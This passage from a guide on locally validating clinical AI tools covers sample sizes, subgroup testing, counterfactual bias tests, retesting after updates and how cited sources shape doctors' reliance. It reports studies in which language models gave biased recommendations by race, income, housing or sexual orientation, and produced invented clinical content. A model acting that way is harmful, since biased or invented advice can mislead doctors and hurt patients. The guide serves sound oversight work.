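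Reviewers should find out why a recommendation received a low grade. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, five clinicians scored how well each recommendation matched the tumour board's decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. They discussed any case where their scores differed by more than one point. If the recommendation scored 3 or less, two surgeons then judged whether the model had understood the case and whether its advice followed the German guideline. This second review helps distinguish advice based on a misread record from advice that differs from the board's decision but is still defensible. Reviewers should also grade separately whether the citations support the advice.

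### How many cases are enough

If the clinicians grade 300 recommendations and find 270 correct, the score is 90 per cent, but another 300 patients would probably have produced a slightly different score. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

| Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
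| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

These intervals use Wilson's method. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), works for large samples, but for 27 out of 30 it gives an impossible upper limit of 101 per cent.

If the 30 cases are the women over 75 in the hospital's sample of 300, the hospital knows much less about how well the system works for them than for its patients as a whole. The system could be wrong for anywhere from one in 33 of them to one in four. Researchers sometimes overlook this uncertainty in published studies. *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models* tested a system on 15 new questions, of which it got 14 right. The paper concluded that this confirmed its earlier results, although the confidence interval for the system's accuracy on the new questions ran from 68.1 to 99.8 per cent.

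A result of zero errors can be especially misleading. Only 14 patients in the Kenyan study were 60 or over, and none of them received harmful advice. Agweyu and colleagues report an interval of 0 to 0 per cent for this result, but an interval of 77 to 100 per cent for 14 out of 14 on other measures. The same method should give 0 to 23 per cent for 0 out of 14, so the clinics can't conclude that the tool is safe for older patients.

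For larger samples with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. If a system makes no dangerous recommendations for 300 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. A hospital that treats 5,000 such patients a year might then see 50 dangerous recommendations a year.

### Choosing the groups to test

A hospital can't test every group in large numbers, so it has to choose. This is where the vendor's disclosures help most. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024) record that its advisory committee on digital health recommended comparing local data with a system's training data. A hospital can make the same comparison with the data the vendor used for validation. The vendor of the blood-thinner product tested it on 400 cases from Arizona, and a buyer might find the following (invented) differences:

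| Group | Vendor's test cases | Hospital's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 or over | 160 (40%) | 45% |
| Creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min | 8 (2%) | 9% |
| Notes partly in Spanish | Not reported | 12% |

The vendor has reasonable evidence on older patients but almost none on patients with severe kidney disease, for whom a wrong dose is also most dangerous. The hospital should therefore test the system on that group first, and then on the patients with Spanish notes. Similarly, HemaGuide's memory holds 1,120 cases of plasma cell disease and 197 of leukaemia, according to its published figures, so a hospital that mainly treats leukaemia should test it on more leukaemia cases.

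A random sample of 300 would include only about 27 patients with a clearance below 30. The hospital could instead draw 100 of these patients and 200 others. Suppose the system is right for 80 of the 100 and for 184 of the 200. Together that is 264 out of 300, or 88 per cent, which is too low for the whole hospital because kidney patients are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.09 × 80 + 0.91 × 92, or about 91 per cent. The hospital should report both this figure and the 80 per cent, since the overall figure doesn't show that the system is less accurate for kidney patients.

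It should also choose the groups before it sees the results, so that it doesn't mistake a chance result for a real weakness.

### Changing only the patient's group

Changing one attribute of a patient and comparing the system's answers (a counterfactual test) can reveal unequal treatment without a large sample of each group.

The Mount Sinai study that produced 1.7 million outputs was a test of this kind. Omar and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave each emergency case 32 different patient backgrounds and collected the nine models' recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

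Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) explains that the researchers compared the models' recommendations for patients whose background was stated with physicians' judgements and with each model's answer when the case mentioned no background. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income, and often only basic tests or none for those on low or middle incomes. The main differences remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

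Summaries of the study sometimes misstate its comparison. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the mental health figure as six to seven times the rate in other groups, but the study's figure is six to seven times the clinically indicated rate.

Omar has since worked on two smaller tests that used the same approach. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used simulated clinic cases. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 synthetic emergency cases and also varied the amount of clinical detail. More independent evidence comes from *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models. One, Qwen, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women's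 need for pain medication lower. The biases differed between models and between tasks, so a hospital can't assume that one model's results apply to another.

A hospital could run 100 of its own cases twice, with and without the word "homeless", and count the recommendations that change. Suppose adding the word moves 14 patients to urgent care and 2 out of it. If the word made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 1,000. The hospital should also repeat the unchanged cases several times as a control. If it finds a bias, it can ask the vendor to change the standing instructions and then repeat the test. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that changes to prompts showed promise in some studies.

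Some differences between groups are medically correct, so the hospital must decide beforehand which ones to accept. If the 79-year-old woman weighed 75 kg, her creatinine clearance would be about 26 mL/min and she would get 2.5 mg of apixaban under the label. A man with the same age, weight and creatinine would have a clearance of about 30 mL/min and would get 5 mg under the general rule, so a model that gave them both the same dose would be wrong.

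The counterfactual test also misses several kinds of unfairness. A model that gives every group the same bad advice passes. Real records also differ by more than a single word. A poor patient may have fewer past tests and shorter notes, and the model may do worse with those gaps even if the word "poor" doesn't affect its advice. It may also infer income from an address or an insurer that the tester forgot to change. A hospital therefore needs both the counterfactual test and graded results from real patients in each group.

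### Testing again after a change

A local test's results apply only to the version the hospital tested. Zoller and colleagues ran 15 cases through different versions of HemaGuide to measure how much its performance depends on the parts around the language model. The model alone matched the tumour board in none of the cases, while the full system matched it in 13. Guideline flowcharts were enough for the simple cases, but the others needed past cases, published literature or a tool for interpreting mutations. A hospital that removed one of these sources could therefore lose accuracy on some patients and see no change in others.

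The hospital should retest the system after any change to the model, the standing instructions, the search or the document collection. Local changes can also affect performance. At the FDA meeting, the radiologist Keith Dreyer said that monitoring typically reveals when a change in scanner settings has made an AI tool worse. He also recommended validating changes to the underlying model separately from the routine checks on its output.

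The easiest way to retest is to keep the original cases and run them again. The hospital should compare the individual answers as well as the totals. Suppose the old and new versions each get 270 of 300 cases right, but the new one fixes 15 old errors and makes 15 new ones. If 10 of the new errors concern patients with severe kidney disease, the update has made the system more dangerous for them, even though its total score is the same.

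Stored cases go out of date, so the hospital should add recent ones and correct the expected answers when a guideline or label changes. Where possible, it should not share the cases with the vendor, who could tune the product to pass them. Some vendors may change a model without telling anyone, so a pharmacist could run the same 20 questions every week and look for sudden shifts in the answers.

### What a small clinic can do

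A clinic with three doctors can't grade 300 cases, but a small test can catch a serious fault. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, three consultants at a German ear, nose and throat department rated three models' advice for 30 randomly selected outpatients and judged whether it put the patient at risk. If a system gets only 18 of 30 cases right, the clinic has enough evidence to reject it.

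Clinics that use the same product can also share the work of testing it. The four health systems in the sepsis study each ran the same analysis on their own patients and pooled the results without exchanging patient data. Ten clinics with 30 cases each would have 300 in total. They should still check each clinic's results separately, because a total of 270 correct could mean that nine clinics had 28 right each and the tenth had 18.

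Radiologists have begun to organise this kind of testing nationally. The FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) describe Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology programme, then with 15 pilot sites, that compares an AI tool's performance at each site with national benchmarks. On the second day of the meeting, a committee member warned that heavier monitoring requirements could leave small and rural hospitals without access to AI. The committee suggested registries or non-profit bodies that would pass performance data back to community hospitals.

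A small clinic can also ask for help in its contract. Useful terms would include:

- notice before any change to the model, standing instructions or document collection
- access to a test copy of the new version during the notice period
- the right to stay on the old version for a time, or to cancel, if the new one does worse
- test results from other customers with similar patients, broken down by group
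- permission to share its own results with other clinics

A clinic with little bargaining power may not get all of these. It should push hardest for advance notice and permission to share, because without them it won't know when to retest and can't combine its 30 cases with anyone else's.

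## Presenting sources so that users check them

Local tests measure how often a system is right, but they can't show whether its answer about the 79-year-old woman is right. Her doctor is usually the last person who can catch a mistake in that answer, and the sources on the screen are of little use unless the doctor reads them.

### How often people open the sources

In everyday use, people rarely check the sources behind AI-generated answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) covers the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When Google put an AI Overview on the results page, about 1 per cent of visits led to a click on a source cited in it. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected them in April, when Google may already have changed some of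 them. People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was an Overview (8 per cent of visits, against 15 per cent without one).

People check sources more in experiments, perhaps because they know that someone is watching. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions and a model's answers.

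| Study | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking on a cited source | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address | 10% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking on a reference | 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking on at least one source | 26% of answers with sources |

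A minority of people do most of the checking. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them.

Nobody appears to have published how often doctors open the sources cited by a clinical chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from a library that searches the medical literature on request. According to *When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches*, its users opened 10 per cent of the links to scholarly articles and 38 per cent of the links to UpToDate, a reference work written for use during patient care. The lower rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, because a reader who opens the best three of 30 articles may have done enough. The higher rate for UpToDate suggests that busy people prefer concise sources.

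### Citations and trust

Ding and colleagues randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. The software found citations by searching for web pages that matched the finished answer. For some participants, it replaced these with pages from other people's questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Ding and colleagues report that people gave higher ratings to answers with citations, and that five citations did no better than one. Trust rose even when the citations were random, although by less than with relevant ones. When people checked the random citations, the benefit disappeared. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant.

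In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may have revealed problems, or people may check when they already have doubts. The researchers favour the second explanation. They measured only how much people said they trusted the answers, so the experiment can't show whether citations led anyone to a worse decision.

### Citations and decisions

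Kim and colleagues measured participants' decisions. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions with help from a model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance and made half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help, which partly explains why so many participants accepted Theta's wrong answers.

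| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is the pattern a hospital would want. Yet even when Theta was wrong, sources raised people's average confidence in their final choice. Without an explanation, it rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

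Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the model is right. With both, people did 6.5 percentage points better on Theta's right answers than with sources alone, and 8.7 points worse on its wrong ones. Adding the explanation therefore gives more correct decisions overall when the model is right more than about 57 per cent of the time (8.7 ÷ (6.5 + 8.7)). But a hospital shouldn't weigh all errors equally, because accepting a dangerous dose can do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

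When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked were still wrong most of the time, even though the sources were real and generally accurate. They had also chosen to click, and might have done better than the others even without clicking.

Contradictions in explanations helped people notice errors without opening a source. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may partly reflect those questions.

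### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical training doesn't prevent automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the danger of a good product, since few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. The radiologists were also rating images, so they had no source document to open.

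*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied a setup closer to a chatbot that cites trials. It compared 46 physicians' answers before and after they saw a model's answer with its citations. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians also rated whether each cited source supported the answer, and these ratings were closely related to what they did next.

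| | No source rated as supporting | At least one rated as supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

When the model was wrong and its sources seemed to back it, physicians gave up a correct answer about two times in three. The experiment can't prove that the citations caused this, because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and those who already found the advice convincing may have read its sources more generously.

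Randomising the advice removes part of this problem. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a trial with ChatGPT-4o to measure automation bias in diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains that the trial compares physicians who receive erroneous recommendations with others who receive error-free ones. This comparison can isolate the harm done by wrong advice, but isolating the effect of citations would also require randomising whether the wrong advice came with a source.

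A randomised trial in cardiology provides some more reassuring evidence. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5 per cent of responses from a model called AMIE. The trial found that cardiologists who oversaw the model usually identified such errors, and that the combination led to fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5 per cent comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out errors they missed.

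### Do sources make users more careful?

Researchers disagree about why citations change people's behaviour. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slow, careful thinking. In their experiment, people who received a wrong answer without an explanation spent 1.39 minutes on the question if the answer had sources and 0.89 minutes if it didn't. Ding and colleagues instead treat a citation as social proof, a sign to people that someone else vouches for the answer, whether or not they look at the citation.

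The content of the sources may explain why the results differ. The links that Kim and colleagues supplied mostly gave accurate information, so they tended to contradict Theta's wrong answers. Forty-five participants wrote that they rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources. In the study of 46 physicians, the problem arose when the sources seemed to agree with the wrong advice. Sources can therefore protect readers who open them and find a contradiction, but they can make matters worse if they appear to support a mistake.

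The second situation is probably common in medicine. A doctor who opens the ARISTOTLE abstract will find support for the claim about strokes and bleeding, and may become more confident in the recommendation without learning that the trial excluded patients with severe kidney disease.

Showing accurate, relevant sources improved people's decisions on average in the experiments, which supports including them. But the results don't support assuming that a doctor will be more careful just because the screen has links on it.

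### Changing the display

In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) randomly assigned 372 people to see the same sources presented in one of four ways. Participants used an AI assistant to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and had to cite at least four sources.

| Display | Times a person opened a source to read | Total reading time |
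|---|---|---|
| List hidden behind a button | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Card that appears under the mouse | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| List below the answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar level with the text | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The hidden list led to the most reading, but it isn't necessarily the best display. The other three displays showed a title and a short extract without a click, so people had less need to open the page. A vendor that reports only how often users click could therefore make its product look better by hiding useful information.

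The display had no significant effect on trust, but it made some difference to the essays' critical-thinking scores, which a language model assigned. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the hidden list when the assistant gave few citations, and higher when it gave many. Based on the rounded coefficients that He and Liu report, the scores would be equal at very roughly 18 citations over the whole conversation. The average conversation had about 26. An answer about apixaban with two or three citations would be well below that point, so a sidebar might distract a doctor more than it helps.

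Participants had also watched a video on how to check sources and couldn't finish without citing some. The experiment therefore shows how people with a reason to use sources respond to different displays, but not which display would persuade a doctor with no such requirement to start checking.

### Clicking on a sentence to see its source

The source for a fact about the patient is usually a note in a long medical record. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a way to find that note quickly. When a clinician clicks on any sentence in an AI-written summary, the software opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

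The software uses semantic ranking to pick the sentence in the note most similar to the statement, and labels the statement "verified" if the similarity score is at least 0.70. The team chose this threshold after clinicians reviewed the matches, but did not validate it statistically.

Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 medical students, residents and senior doctors tried the interface in video calls of about 30 minutes. They read summaries of two invented patient records, one about an ankle injury and the other covering several years of care by different specialists, and checked whatever they wanted while thinking aloud. They gave the interface an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nearly half rated their willingness to recommend it at 9 or 10 out of 10, while 13 per cent rated theirs at 6 or less. Several said they liked being able to check an important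 statement without losing their place.

This was a formative study, the kind that helps designers improve a product. Parambath and colleagues did not compare the interface with ordinary citations or measure how long checks took, whether the checks were accurate, or whether clinicians noticed unsupported statements. The results show that clinicians liked the interface, but it is still unknown whether it would help them catch a wrong dose.

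The "verified" label is also risky, because similar sentences can have different or even opposite meanings. "She takes apixaban 5 mg" and "she takes apixaban 2.5 mg" differ by one number and might well pass the similarity threshold. A doctor who trusts the label without clicking would miss the difference. The software also highlights only one source sentence, even if the summary combines several.

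### What a check costs

The time needed for checking each day is

minutes a day = answers × claims checked per answer × minutes per claim

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but didn't open one, a difference of about a minute. Finding the exclusion criteria in a trial report might take three minutes, and reading a quotation already on the screen perhaps 15 seconds. Suppose a doctor reads 20 answers a day with eight claims each:

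| Time per claim | All 160 claims | One claim per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 minute | 2 hours 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 15 seconds | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |

Users can't check every claim if each check takes three minutes. Even a single check can use up the time a model saves. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 physicians, those using a model took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 seconds for those using only conventional resources. A one-minute check would take longer than that 46-second difference. In an emergency, even 15 seconds may be too long, which is partly why the FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions.

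Doctors also have less reason to check as products become more accurate, although the errors that remain may be just as dangerous. If one claim in ten is wrong and a check always reveals the error, a doctor who spends a minute per claim finds an error every 10 minutes on average. If one in 100 is wrong, it takes 100 minutes. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, so making checks quicker may reduce automation bias as well as save time.

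### Designing the screen

Doctors have time for only a few checks, so the screen should first show the claim that decides the treatment. If the 79-year-old woman is to take apixaban, that claim is the dose. A general account of atrial fibrillation can go further down or behind a button.

The software should also show the relevant passage beside each important claim. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees designs in which clicking a citation or highlighted text opens a panel with extracts from the source. For a claim that could change the prescription, it would be better to show the extract automatically, because most people won't click.

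Such a quotation has to be exact. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) proposes a useful measure, the certified claim rate, which is the share of an answer's claims that pass two checks. Software first checks that each quotation occurs word for word in the source, and a second model then judges whether the valid quotations fully support the claim. If an answer makes ten claims, eight have a valid quotation and six of those have full support, the rate is 60 per cent. The first check is simple and reliable, but in the second the model can make the usual errors of an automated judge.

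A quotation that supports the claim may still describe different patients, so the study's limits should appear next to the patient's own data. If she weighs 65 kg, the screen might show the following, with the exact words of each source in place of these summaries:

| Claim | Source | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| If she takes apixaban, the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily. | Label: 2.5 mg for a clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min | Clearance 22 mL/min, calculated from her weight, age, sex and creatinine |
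| Apixaban caused fewer strokes and less major bleeding than warfarin. | ARISTOTLE: patients needed a clearance of at least 25 mL/min | Would not have qualified |
| She will not need further kidney tests. | No source found | Doctor to decide |

The second row shows the doctor a mismatch that would otherwise appear only several pages into the trial report. This helps with the problem that an ordinary citation can make worse.

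The third row marks a claim that has no source. Twenty-nine of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave no sources, so at least some readers treat a missing source as a warning. The clinicians who tested the click-to-inspect interface preferred a page without permanent citation markers. The software can partly satisfy both groups by marking only claims that have no source, but readers may then assume that every unmarked claim is sound. The software should therefore also mark claims whose source doesn't fully support them, and a short note should explain that an unmarked claim may still be wrong for this patient.

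No experiment has tested this combination on doctors, so a hospital should test it before relying on it. The hospital could give doctors invented cases in which some of the advice is wrong, randomly assign them to see either plain links or this table, and record how many errors they catch and how long they take. Some of the wrong advice should come with a source that seems to support it, because the physicians in the 2026 study did worst on such cases. If doctors catch 60 of 100 planted errors with the table and 40 of 100 with links, the table is better, even if they click on fewer sources.
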